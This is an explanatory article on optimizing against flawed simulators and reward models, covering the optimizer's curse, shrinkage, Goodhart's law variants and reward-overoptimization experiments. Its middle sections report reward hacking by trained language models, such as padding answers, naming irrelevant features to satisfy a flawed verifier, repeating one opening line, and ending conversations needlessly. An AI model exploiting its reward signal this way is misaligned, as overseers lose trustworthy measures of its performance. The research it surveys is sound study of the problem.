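# Optimizing safely against flawed simulators and reward models: engineering methods and their use in AI training

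## Why optimizers exploit errors in their models

Optimizing against a model means searching for a good design or behavior using the model's predictions in place of real outcomes. Engineers do this because they cannot build and test every candidate part. They use a computer to predict how each candidate would perform, run an optimizer (any procedure that searches for the best predicted value) over thousands of candidates, and build the one with the best prediction. AI developers do something similar when they train a language model to give answers that people like. People cannot read millions of answers, so a second model scores them. In both cases the model used for prediction is partly wrong, and the search tends to end at a candidate whose predicted performance is better than its real performance. Engineers have ways of dealing with this, from checking the model beforehand to testing the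 finished product, and researchers have tried many of the same methods on language models.

The score that the optimizer maximizes is the *proxy*. The quantity that people want is the *true objective*.

### A drone wing and a language model

A *simulator* is a computer model, usually built from physics, that predicts how a design will behave. To predict a part's strength, engineers mostly use finite-element analysis, which divides the part into small pieces and solves the equations of elasticity for all of them together. A detailed run can take hours, which is too long for a search that needs thousands of runs. Engineers therefore run the simulator on a limited number of designs and fit a *surrogate model* to the results. This is a statistical approximation that quickly estimates the results for designs in between.

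In *Engineering.ai*, Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025) had a team of AI agents design a drone wing this way. The agents ran 432 finite-element configurations, varying the width of the spar and the thickness of the ribs and shell. They then fitted a Gaussian process, a surrogate that interpolates between known points and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. A search over the surrogate found a wing with a predicted stress of 224 megapascals, 18.1 percent below the best configuration on the original grid. The surrogate accounted for 86 percent of the variance in stress. Because the search minimized predicted stress, it favored wings whose stress the surrogate underestimated, and only a new finite-element run on the chosen wing can show how much of the 18.1 percent is real. That run would not show how far the finite-element model differs from a real wing in flight.

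To collect preference data for a language model, developers have it write two responses to the same prompt, and a person or another AI marks the better one. Developers then train a *reward model*, a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a score. They usually calculate the probability that people prefer response A to response B as 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)), where r_A and r_B are the responses' scores, and training adjusts the network until these probabilities fit the recorded choices.

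Developers commonly optimize against the finished reward model in two ways. *Best-of-n* draws n responses from the language model and keeps the one with the highest score, leaving the model unchanged. Reinforcement learning changes the language model, called the *policy* in this setting, so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Developers usually subtract from the score a penalty for moving away from the *reference policy*, the model they started from. They measure this change by the *KL divergence*, the average of ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over responses y drawn from the policy, where π(y) and π_ref(y) are the probabilities of y under the policy and the reference policy. The KL divergence is zero when the two policies agree and grows as the policy gives more probability to responses that the reference policy would rarely produce. Best-of-n also shifts the distribution of responses, by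 a KL divergence of at most ln n − (n − 1)/n, or about 3.6 for n = 100, so the same measure applies to both methods.

A reward model approximates human judgment roughly as a surrogate approximates its simulator. But the reward model isn't grounded in physics, and engineers can't run human judgment overnight on a new batch of points at a known accuracy, as they can with a simulator.

### The optimizer's curse

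A search that picks the option with the highest estimated value tends to pick one whose value is overestimated, even if the estimates are too low as often as they are too high. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). Suppose an analyst estimates the values of three options that are all truly worth zero, with independent errors that follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation one. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the three has a mean of 0.85, so the analyst who picks that option should expect its true value to fall short of its estimate by 0.85. The expected shortfall is 1.03 with four options and 1.54 with ten.

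The bias runs in the same direction when the options are not equally good. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof. Call the chosen option C and the option with the highest true value B. The disappointment is C's estimate minus C's true value. This is at least C's estimate minus B's true value, because B's true value is the highest. That difference is at least B's estimate minus B's true value, because C has the highest estimate. If the estimates are unbiased, the last difference averages zero, so the average disappointment cannot be negative.

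Real differences between the options reduce the optimizer's curse, though less than Smith and Winkler first thought. Their paper gave figures for three options with true values −Δ, 0 and Δ, but a mistake in the simulation made several of them far too small. *Correction to: The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) raises the expected overestimate from 0.22 to 0.54 standard deviations at Δ = 1, and from 0.05 to 0.21 at Δ = 2. The overestimate at Δ = 1 is this large even though the analyst picks the right option 73 percent of the time. Errors that the options share do no such harm, because the search selects on the part of the error that differs between candidates. If a simulator overstates the stiffness of every design by the same amount, the ranking doesn't change, and a shared error that is as likely to be high as low averages out.

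The bias can be large. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) had language models rewrite their own instructions over many rounds, keeping a rewrite whenever it scored better on a fixed set of test questions. The final score exceeded the accuracy on held-out questions by 13 to 20 percentage points with 16 test questions, and by 1 to 5 points with 256. Statisticians call this overfitting. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (Iyengar, Lam and Wang, 2023) shows that a decision chosen for its performance on a sample looks better on that sample, on average, than it is.

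### Shrinkage

Now suppose the options differ at random. Each option's true value is drawn from a standard normal distribution, the proxy score is that value plus an independent standard normal error, and the optimizer picks the highest-scoring of 100 options. The scores have variance 2, and the largest of 100 standard normal draws averages 2.51, so the winner's score averages 2.51 × √2, or about 3.5. Because true value and error have the same distribution, each makes up half of that score on average, so the winner's true value averages only about 1.8.

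Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, gives the overestimate for any such case as √(V(1 − λ)) × m_n. Here V is the variance of the error, λ is the share of the score's variance that comes from true quality, and m_n is the expected maximum of n standard normal draws. With V = 1 and λ = ½, the formula gives the same 1.8. As n increases, m_n grows slowly and never exceeds √(2 ln n), according to *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026).

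The halving is an instance of a correction that follows from Bayes' rule. Suppose that before anyone looks at an estimate, true values v follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance τ², and that an estimate x equals v plus a normal error with variance s². Given x, the probability density of v is proportional to

exp(−(v − μ)²/2τ² − (x − v)²/2s²).

The exponent is quadratic in v, so this is again a normal distribution, and its mean lies where the derivative of the exponent is zero: (v − μ)/τ² = (x − v)/s². Solving for v gives

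v = μ + b(x − μ), with b = τ²/(τ² + s²).

Each estimate moves toward the prior mean μ, and noisier estimates move farther. Smith and Winkler propose choosing the option with the highest shrunken estimate. If the prior and the error variances are right, the curse disappears, because each shrunken estimate is already the average of v given everything the chooser has seen, and picking the largest adds no information.

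Shrinkage often changes the forecast without changing the choice. When every option has the same prior and the same error variance, b is the same for all of them, so the same option wins with a forecast closer to the prior mean. Unequal error variances can reverse the order of the options. Suppose μ = 0 and τ² = 1, and one option has an estimate of 2 with error variance 0.25 while another has an estimate of 3 with error variance 4. The shrinkage factors are 1/1.25 = 0.8 and 1/5 = 0.2, so the estimate of 2 shrinks to 1.6 and the estimate of 3 shrinks to 0.6.

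In Hu and Tang's experiments, shrinkage predicted the winning rewrites' held-out advantage well. With 16 questions, their measured advantage exceeded the held-out one by 5.0 points on average, and shrinkage brought the two within 0.6 points of each other. Shrinkage helped less with choosing rewrites, since an acceptance rule built on the same Bayesian formula did not beat simply keeping a rewrite if it scored better over whole runs.

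Shrinkage also requires values for μ, τ and s. Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues, who work on online experiments at Meta, warn in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025) that Bayesian estimates are sensitive to the choice of prior, arguably most of all after selection. Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse* adds that if the prior or the error variances are badly wrong somewhere, a wide enough search will find the place. If the model assigns a small s to a bad design, shrinkage barely lowers its inflated score. This seems to be the central difficulty with using shrinkage for reward models, because nobody has independent estimates of the error variance for every text a language model could write.

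### Disappointment and decline

*The optimizer's curse* (Gelman, 2026) states explicitly that the curse is an over-optimistic estimate, and that the decision itself may be perfectly good. In the example, the best of 100 is worth 1.8, while a random pick is worth zero. We call this *disappointment*, meaning that the result is good but worse than predicted. A more serious problem is *decline*, where further optimization makes the result itself worse. When researchers write about overoptimization of reward models, they mean decline.

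The score is the true value plus the error, so the average true value among options with a given score is that score minus their average error. Stronger selection keeps helping as long as the average error rises by less than one point for each extra point of score. Where it rises by more than one point, selecting for higher scores lowers the average true value. With independent normal errors of equal variance, the average error rises by 1 − b for each point of score, which is always less than one. The highest-scoring option therefore still has the highest expected true value no matter how many options the optimizer considers, although the expected gap between its score and its true value grows without limit as options are added.

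*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) gives a noise-free example. A treatment t can take any value from 0 to 1. Its true benefit rises linearly to a peak close to t = 1, then falls linearly to zero at t = 1. An analyst with unlimited data fits a single straight line through the origin. If the peak is at 0.99 and has height 1, the line's root-mean-square error is about 0.06, which most people would call an excellent fit. The predicted benefit is highest at t = 1, where it is 0.995 but the true benefit is zero.

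The table shows best-of-n applied to both cases. The noise columns use the same options as the earlier example. In the line columns, the optimizer draws n treatments at random and keeps the one with the highest prediction.

| n | Noise: average score | Noise: average true value | Fitted line: average prediction | Fitted line: average true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
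| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 0.99 | 0.63 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 0.99 | 0.10 |

At n = 10, the fitted line looks more trustworthy than the other proxy. Its flaw covers one percent of the range, so ten random draws usually miss it, but a thousand almost always hit it. More data would not help, since the analyst already has an unlimited amount. Splitting the data, the standard cure for overfitting, works on noise but fails here because a second line fitted to a separate sample would have the same flaw in the same place.

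Optimizers exploit errors in the surrogate models that engineers use. *HFORD* (2026), which presents a method for designing millimeter-wave circuit elements, uses the term "optimization illusion" for cases where a surrogate is accurate on held-out designs but yields an optimum that fails in full electromagnetic simulation. The error can also be specific to one output. In *Simplified Swarm Optimization for Surrogate-Assisted Reliability Design* (Yeh, 2026), predictions of ceramic stress in a power module were up to 26 percent too optimistic at the designs the optimizers reached, while predictions of warpage remained accurate.

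Random noise can also cause decline if it is larger for worse options. Arbital gives an example with five actions worth $10 each, estimated with a standard deviation of $2, and five worth −$20 each, estimated with a standard deviation of $100. The highest of the ten estimates belongs to a bad action about nine times in ten. Choosing the highest estimate therefore yields about −$17 on average, compared with −$5 for a random pick. Self-improvement loops have the same structure when most proposed changes are harmful, because keeping the current version gives a gain of exactly zero, while every proposal's measured gain is noisy. Hu and Tang prove that, with equally harmful proposals and fresh test questions each round, such a loop gets steadily worse even though every accepted change appears to be an improvement when tested. They saw this degradation in exploratory runs, but not in the pre-registered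 runs that followed. Heavy-tailed errors, where extreme values are far more common than under a normal distribution, can also undo the gains from selection, even when the errors are independent of the true value.

### The four Goodhart effects

Much of the writing on AI discusses these failures as cases of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart. The law holds that a measure stops being a good one once people aim at it. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four mechanisms.

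In *regressional* Goodhart, the proxy equals the goal plus a random error, so selecting for a high proxy value also selects for a high error. Manheim and Garrabrant hold that no inexact measure can avoid this, which is right in the sense that the goal value will fall short of the proxy value on average. But in their simple model, which has normal noise of constant variance, selecting harder on the proxy does not lower the expected goal value if the goal is also normally distributed.

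*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when selection pushes into a region where the usual relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. The model may always have been too simple, with a defect that doesn't show in the ordinary range. Or the system itself may behave differently in the new region. For example, a formula for the strength of a strut in compression works until the strut is so slender that it buckles. A reward model is at risk in both ways when it scores text unlike anything its raters compared. Extremal Goodhart is the most common reason true performance declines in engineering optimization, and most engineering remedies target it.

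*Causal* Goodhart occurs when an optimizer intervenes on something that correlates with the goal but doesn't cause it. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a planner who uses a model of wind speeds to place windmills but forgets that windmills slow the wind. For reward models, suppose raters preferred long answers because these tended to cover more. A policy can then raise its score by writing longer answers that don't cover any more.

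*Adversarial* Goodhart requires another agent that has its own goals and knows that someone is using the measure, and acts on that knowledge. A wing has no goals, and engineering methods for simulators don't account for this case. Structural engineers have never had to ask whether their materials could be such agents, but the question does arise for a language model in training.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

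Most of the engineering remedies depend on distinguishing two kinds of uncertainty about how a design will turn out. *Aleatory* uncertainty comes from variation in the world, such as differences in gusts between flights or in strength between castings of the same alloy. More data describes this variation better but does not reduce it. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, so data can reduce it. For example, the surrogate's error on a wing that nobody has simulated is epistemic, and one finite-element run of that wing removes it.

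The optimizer's curse arises from epistemic uncertainty. If an engineer knows the distribution of casting strengths exactly and uses it to compute each design's average performance, the best design will perform as computed on average, however widely the castings vary. Variation still matters because weak castings may break. When data is scarce, variation also creates epistemic error, since the average of only five castings, for example, differs from the true average by chance. A search can then select designs because of that error.

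When raters disagree about which of two responses is better, the uncertainty is close to aleatory, because asking more people measures the split more precisely but does not end the disagreement. The reward model's uncertainty is epistemic for a kind of response that no rater has seen. An ordinary reward model returns a single number in either case, so two responses with nearly equal scores may be a pair on which people would divide evenly, or a pair about which the training data contained no information.

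## How reward model overoptimization is measured

To find the point where further optimization starts to lower the true objective, researchers need to measure that objective at many points during optimization. For a language model, that means asking people to compare outputs, and neighboring points differ so little that each would require a great many comparisons. Most researchers therefore replace the people with a second, stronger reward model. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) introduced this design at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, and later studies follow it closely.

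### The gold-reward experiment

Gao and colleagues treated the scores of one reward model, the *gold* model, as the truth. For this they used the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to follow instructions. A language model wrote two responses to each prompt, and the researchers marked the one with the higher gold score as preferred. They produced 100,000 such comparisons, set a tenth aside for validation, and used the rest to train proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. The training data showed which response was preferred but did not include the gold scores.

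They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against one proxy at a time, using best-of-n or reinforcement learning. They also scored the same responses with the gold model, but didn't use those scores in the optimization. They shifted both sets of scores so that the reference policy averaged zero on each, and plotted them against the KL divergence. The proxy score keeps rising as the divergence grows, while the gold score rises, peaks and then falls. The disappointment is the gap between the two curves, and the decline is the gold score's fall after its peak.

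A single large pool of N responses per prompt is enough to estimate the best-of-n gold score for every n up to N. The response with the i-th lowest proxy score in the pool has the highest proxy score in C(i − 1, n − 1) of the C(N, n) possible subsets of size n, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Weighting each response's gold score by this fraction and summing gives an estimate that varies much less than one from a few randomly drawn subsets.

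### The KL divergence of best-of-n

The previous section's formula gives the horizontal position of a best-of-n result from n alone. To derive it, rank the reference policy's possible responses to a prompt by proxy score, and let u be the share of them that score lower than a given response. For a random response, u is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of n lies below u only if all n responses do, which has probability uⁿ, so its density is n·uⁿ⁻¹. The KL divergence is the average of ln(n·uⁿ⁻¹) over this density, which equals ln n plus n − 1 times the average of ln u. That last average is −1/n, so

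KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

For n = 1,000 this is 6.9 − 1.0 = 5.9 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), and for n = 60,000 it is 10.0. The derivation assumes that no two responses tie, and the true KL divergence can be lower when they do. For example, it is zero at every n for a policy that always gives the same answer. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that the formula is an upper bound in general.

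### The two curves

Gao and colleagues found that the gold reward follows a simple curve in d, the square root of the KL divergence, with a different form for each method:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

The coefficients α and β depend on the proxy's size and training data. For best-of-n, the slope of the gold reward is α − 2βd, so the reward peaks at α²/(4β) when d = α/(2β). It returns to zero at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β − β ln d, so the reward peaks at β·e^(α/β − 1) when d = e^(α/β − 1). It returns to zero at e times that distance, or about 7.4 times the KL divergence. The reinforcement learning formula cannot be right at the very start of training, because its slope at d = 0 is infinite.

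Suppose α = 1 and β = 0.2 for best-of-n. The gold reward then peaks at d = 2.5, a KL divergence of 6.25, which takes about 1,400 samples per prompt. It falls back to zero at a KL divergence of 25, which would take roughly 200 billion samples. KL divergence grows so slowly with the number of samples that, with a decent proxy, few people would ever see the gold reward decline.

Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve from data up to n = 1,000, and the curve still held when they ran the experiment up to n = 60,000. The evidence for the logarithm in the other curve is weaker. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applied that curve to methods that train the policy on preferences without a separate reward model, using win rates judged by GPT-4 as the gold score. The curve fitted well, but the best-of-n form, a quadratic in d, fitted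 about equally well.

Larger proxies had a smaller β under both methods, so the gold reward peaked later and higher. Using Manheim and Garrabrant's terms, Gao and colleagues attribute the α term partly to regressional Goodhart and the β term mostly to extremal Goodhart. Normally distributed noise alone never makes the gold reward fall, so they infer that another mechanism does. This is an interpretation of the fits, since no run isolated either mechanism.

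In the same experiments, reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same change in proxy score, so a KL value that is safe for one method is little guide to what is safe for the other. The two methods' curves were much closer when gold score was plotted against proxy score. The gold score of a 6-billion-parameter policy peaked at almost the same KL divergence as that of a 1.2-billion-parameter policy, though the larger policy gained less from optimization because it started from a better level.

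### How much preference data is worth

Gao and colleagues also varied the number of comparisons used to train the proxies. With fewer than about 2,000, the proxies hardly beat chance. More data helped beyond that point, but α and β followed no clean rule. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose a rule in which the best achievable gain grows as the square root of the smaller of ln M and K, where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL budget.

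Their theory uses a simplified world with a large number of possible responses. The gold reward of each is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. A given prompt makes each response admissible with probability p, which stands for how far comparisons collected on some prompts carry over to others. The reference policy picks an admissible response without information about rewards, while the optimized policy picks after seeing the comparisons. If Δ is the optimized policy's average gold reward minus μ, then

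Δ ≤ σ√(2·min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

The proof bounds the gain twice, and the smaller bound applies. The bound from K uses the fact that the average of a function f under a distribution P is at most the KL divergence of P from Q plus the logarithm of the average of e^f under Q. Let P be the optimized policy, Q the reference policy, and f = t(R − μ), where R is the reward of the chosen response and t is any positive number. Under the reference policy, R is a normal draw, so the average of e^f is e^(t²σ²/2). This gives tΔ ≤ K + t²σ²/2, and dividing by t gives Δ ≤ K/t + tσ²/2. The right side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where the bound becomes Δ ≤ σ√(2K).

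M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which at most 2pM are admissible on average. The comparisons give no information about any other response, so picking one gains nothing on average. At best, the policy picks the compared response with the highest reward. Among m compared responses, the highest reward averages at most σ√(2 ln m) above μ, as in the optimizer's curse. Adding one option with zero gain, for cases where every compared response is bad, gives the bound from the data, σ√(2 ln(1 + 2pM)).

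The proof holds for every way of fitting a reward model to the comparisons, provided that nobody chose the pairs with knowledge of the rewards. But it relies heavily on the assumption that rewards are independent, so that learning that one response is good gives no information about a similar one. If human preferences depended on only five features of a text, a few thousand comparisons might be enough to rank every possible response, and the data limit would largely disappear. Experiments are therefore needed to test whether ln M describes real reward models.

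Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model, Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward, and Qwen3 proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. A 4-billion-parameter policy wrote 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, and the researchers paired these into 300,000 comparisons. They trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 of these comparisons, adding all the comparisons for a prompt together. For each proxy, they ran best-of-n on 128 new prompts with n up to 8,192, where the KL divergence is 8.0, and recorded the highest gold score at any n.

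For the smallest proxy, a curve of the form a + b√(ln M) explained 99.2 percent of the variance in these peaks. A curve in √M explained 80.3 percent and a straight line in M 57.1 percent, so the experiment clearly rules out fast growth with data. A curve in ln M fitted almost as well as √(ln M), explaining 99.0 percent, because the two are nearly linearly related between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the two larger proxies, √(ln M) fitted better than ln M by a statistically significant margin. When Aouad and colleagues drew the labels at random according to the gold scores, which flipped a third of them, ln M fitted slightly better for the smallest proxy. The results also held when they reweighted the sampled responses to imitate reinforcement learning under a KL penalty, though they did not train any policy.

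Raising M from 10⁴ to 10⁸ doubles ln M, from 9.2 to 18.4. If p is close to one and K is large enough, this ten-thousandfold increase in data raises the gain by 41 percent. With p = 0.01, ln(pM) triples and the gain rises by 73 percent, from a lower starting point. The fitted curves have a free constant that makes these ratios uncertain but does not affect the increments. If the curve continues that far, going from 10⁴ to 10⁸ comparisons would add about 1.2 times as much gold reward as was gained over the experiment's whole range.

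### Choosing the KL budget

According to Aouad and colleagues, K should grow in proportion to ln(pM). A smaller budget leaves some of the information in the comparisons unused, and a larger one risks overoptimization. Ten times as much data adds ln 10, or about 2.3, to the logarithm. In best-of-n, adding 2.3 nats to K takes ten times as many samples, so n may grow in proportion to M. A developer with a hundred million comparisons would then need ten thousand times as many samples per prompt as one with ten thousand, so only reinforcement learning could realistically use such a large budget.

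The theory doesn't determine the KL budget. Aouad and colleagues prove that some choice of comparisons achieves a gain proportional to √(min{K, ln(p√(2M))}), and for large M this logarithm is about half the logarithm in the upper bound. With p = 1 and M = 10,000, more KL could stop helping at any point from 5 to 10 nats, or from about 400 to 54,000 samples. Nobody knows p for a real dataset. In their experiment, p = 1 would mean that the limit on the gain switches from data to KL at about 1,500 comparisons, yet the measured peaks kept rising up to 300,000 comparisons. The law is more useful for adjusting a budget that already works. A developer who has found the best K at one M can add between 1.2 and 2.3 nats for each tenfold increase in data.

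The formula gives a plateau beyond K = ln(1 + 2pM). Because the formula is only an upper bound on the gain, the actual gain could still decline, but the formula doesn't predict that it will. The proof that the gain is achievable uses a proxy equal to the average gold reward given all the comparisons. This is the fully shrunken estimate that Smith and Winkler recommend, and optimizing it harder cannot lower the expected gold reward. The experiment doesn't settle whether the plateau is correct, because the fits use only the height of each peak.

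Whether the true value declines under best-of-n depends on the proxy's errors among the responses it ranks highest. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, write the expected true value under best-of-n as the average of Q(u) over the density n·uⁿ⁻¹, where Q(u) is the average true value of responses at rank u under the proxy, scaled from 0 (lowest) to 1 (highest). The expected true value can fall as n grows only if Q decreases somewhere. Suppose the true value is bounded and the proxy's error is independent of it. With normal errors, the expected true value approaches its maximum as n grows. With errors from a Laplace distribution, whose tails shrink exponentially, it levels off below the maximum. With heavier tails, it eventually returns to the average for a random response. The plateau of Aouad and colleagues and the decline that Gao and colleagues measured can therefore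 both be right, for proxies with different errors.

### What a gold model cannot show

The difference between a proxy's score and human judgment is the difference between the proxy and the gold model plus the difference between the gold model and people. The gold-reward experiment measures only the first. If the gold model scores long answers too highly, the proxies learn to do the same, and a policy that pads its answers appears to improve on both curves. Gao and colleagues list correlation between reward models among their limitations, and also note that raters sometimes prefer responses that only look like what they wanted.

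Researchers usually justify the design by pointing out that the gold model is larger than the proxy. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a small proxy imitating a large gold model as a simulation of a large reward model imitating a still more complex human one. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) gives the same justification for its 7-billion-parameter gold model. The size gap does make the proxy miss detail, but it doesn't remove mistakes that both models make because their training data is similar.

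*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter gold judge on Reddit votes for stories, then used its verdicts to train smaller judges from the same Qwen3 family. Some of the smaller judges gave only a verdict, and others wrote out their reasoning first. The gold judge, itself a verdict-only model, rated the policies trained with verdict-only judges higher in seven of eight matched settings. A different, larger Qwen3 model preferred the outputs from the verdict-only side in 42 of 80 cases, which is close to chance. In one setting, 94 percent of the stories from the highly rated policy began with the same line. A model that compares one pair at a time cannot detect this repetition, though a person reading twenty of the stories would notice it at once.

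A second gold model helps less than it seems to, because a high correlation between two models' scores can come from shared mistakes as well as from shared accuracy. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) averages two gold models with different base models, whose scores on reference outputs correlate at 0.925. The one built on Qwen rated Qwen responses only about 0.05 standard deviations higher than the other did, but both could still be making the same mistakes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that the errors of judges from different companies are about as correlated as those of judges from the same company. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) used questions with known correct answers and found that each judge model overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it would have given the same answer.

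### Exact checks in place of a gold model

Researchers can measure the true objective without a gold model in mathematics, where problems have known answers, and in programming, where code can be run against tests. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) measured accuracy against correct answers, with n as high as 8,192. At that n, with Phi-3-Mini as the policy and a 1.4-billion-parameter reward model, accuracy on grade-school mathematics was 5.6 percent below that of an unselected response. A 3-billion-parameter reward model raised it by 12 percent at the same n, and raised accuracy on harder mathematics by 42 percent. The decline with the smaller reward model therefore does not come from the use of a gold model.

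Gui and colleagues reached a similar result on a wider set of tasks. Across 65 combinations of task and reward model, declines were rare and all occurred in code generation. The researchers sampled only 32 responses per prompt, which corresponds to a KL divergence of 2.5, so they could easily have missed a flaw confined to the top thousandth of responses. In larger pools of 256 answers to mathematics problems, four reward models showed no statistically supported decline in the normal format. One of the four did show a decline when the researchers hid the question from it, with accuracy peaking at n = 4 and ending 6 percentage points lower.

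Reinforcement learning leads to overoptimization more readily than best-of-n. The proxies in *Rent-Seeking Language Models* produced a rise and fall under reinforcement learning, but not under best-of-n with n up to 256. *Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a model on legal questions and measured its accuracy on 84 held-out examples. Between the 15th and 45th training steps, the proxy reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09 while accuracy fell from 50 to 33 percent. The logged KL divergence was still below 0.01. If that figure is an average per token, which training software often logs, the divergence per response would be hundreds of times larger. Even so, accuracy was falling at the first recorded steps, with no sign of the early gain in Gao and colleagues' curves.

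*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) introduces a task in which a program can check both an answer and the reasons given for it. A set of rules allows or blocks an AI agent's action according to ten features of the situation, and the model must name the features that decided the case. Because there are only 124,416 situations, the program can work out exactly which features matter. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model on several flawed scoring rules and calculated the true score of every response.

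One rule checked whether the named features were enough to determine the decision, but did not penalize irrelevant ones. The model learned to name about eight features when three were enough. Its proxy score reached 0.94 while its true score fell from 0.73 to 0.67, whereas training on the exact score raised the true score to 0.87 on average. A second rule checked only the decision itself. The model satisfied it almost immediately, so 137 of the 150 training steps provided no signal and the true score stayed near its starting level. A third rule could not distinguish between closely related features, yet one run with it ended at 0.84, about as good as one of the two runs on the exact score. Knowing that a proxy is flawed is evidently not enough to predict that the true score will fall.

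### Human judgment

Exact checks work only for tasks with exact answers. For conversation, the best evidence comes from products in use, where developers compare a few finished models and do not trace a curve. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) reports results for 15 successive versions of a chat model. Over the first six updates, the reward model gave win rates of 53.6 to 57.6 percent, but human raters preferred the new version to the previous one only 50.2 to 52.5 percent of the time. The human win rate against GPT-4o rose from 38.5 to 46.2 percent over the same updates, so the models did improve, but by less than the reward model indicated.

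*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) tested stronger optimization on live users. Its reward model predicted whether a user would give a message a "Love" reaction. A moderately optimized version received 9.7 percent more of these reactions than the baseline, and an aggressively optimized one received 28 percent more. Reaction counts therefore showed no overoptimization, but when the researchers read the conversations, they found that the aggressive version had begun to end them unnecessarily.

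## Checking a model before optimizing against it

Before engineers use a simulator to choose a design, they check whether the software solves its equations correctly (*verification*) and whether the equations match reality closely enough for the decision (*validation*). They often also adjust uncertain parameters until the simulator agrees with measurements (*calibration*). These checks should end in a statement of where the simulator is reliable. Optimization makes that statement harder to write, because the search may end at a design that nobody anticipated when planning the checks.

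### The order of the checks

To verify a finite-element model, engineers run it on problems with known solutions and refine the mesh until the answer barely changes. With many methods, halving the size of the elements cuts the numerical error to about a quarter. Suppose the predicted stress is 212 megapascals on one mesh and 203 on a mesh with elements half the size. The drop of 9 is about three quarters of the first mesh's error, so that error was about 12, and the exact solution of the equations is close to 200. Verification requires no measurements of a real part because it tests only the computation.

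Validation needs measurements. NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (NASA-STD-7009B, 2024) defines it as determining how accurately a model represents the real world "from the perspective of the intended uses". A model of a wing can therefore be valid for predicting how far the tip bends but not for predicting where a crack will start.

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) has separate standards for solid mechanics (V&V 10), fluid flow and heat transfer (V&V 20), and medical devices (V&V 40). V&V 20 gives a formula for the comparison. Let E be the simulated value minus the measured one. The model's own error then lies roughly within E ± u, where

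u = √(u_num² + u_input² + u_meas²)

combines the uncertainties of the numerical solution, the simulator's inputs and the measurement. If a simulated temperature is 3 degrees above the measured one and these uncertainties are 1, 2 and 2 degrees, then u is 3, and the model's error could be anything from 0 to 6 degrees. The formula applies to the conditions of the experiment. V&V 20 leaves conditions between and beyond the experiments to engineering judgment, and an optimizer usually ends up at such conditions.

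In the handbook that accompanies its standard, NASA (2026) calls validation before full verification "a highly risky practice". If the simulator disagrees with a measurement, engineers may blame the physics when the cause is a programming error. Calibration can make this worse, because a parameter adjusted to fit the data may compensate for the error only in the tested conditions. For the same reason, engineers cannot use the measurements they calibrated with as evidence that the calibrated model is valid.

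NASA calls the region of inputs where a simulator compares well with measurements the *domain of validation*. The simulator will usually run far outside this domain, up to limits of operation set by its design. NASA permits this extrapolation, but anyone who reports results from beyond the limits of operation must attach a warning. When there are many inputs, engineers need to define the domain carefully, because a search can combine ordinary values into a design that resembles nothing they tested, even if they tested the full range of each input separately.

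NASA notes that a surrogate model has its simulator's assumptions and limitations as well as its own. When surrogates built by machine learning support critical decisions, they must pass the same credibility checks as other models.

### Wrong parameters or a wrong model

When a simulator disagrees with measurements, the cause may be a wrong parameter value or missing physics. Marc Kennedy and Anthony O'Hagan put both into one equation in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models* (2001). In its simplest form, a measurement y under conditions x is

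y = η(x, θ) + δ(x) + ε.

Here η is the simulator's output, θ is its uncertain parameters, δ is a *discrepancy function* for the error that remains even with the right parameters, and ε is measurement noise. Kennedy and O'Hagan model η and δ as Gaussian processes and estimate θ and δ together. If an engineer leaves out δ, calibration adjusts θ to compensate for the missing physics.

Suppose a bracket bends by L + 0.1L² millimeters under a load of L kilonewtons, and the simulator predicts θL. The physically correct θ is 1, the bracket's flexibility under small loads. Fitting θ by least squares to exact measurements at loads between 0 and 2 kilonewtons gives 1.15, and the calibrated simulator then matches every measurement to within 0.1 millimeters. At 6 kilonewtons it predicts 6.9 millimeters, while the real bracket bends by 9.6.

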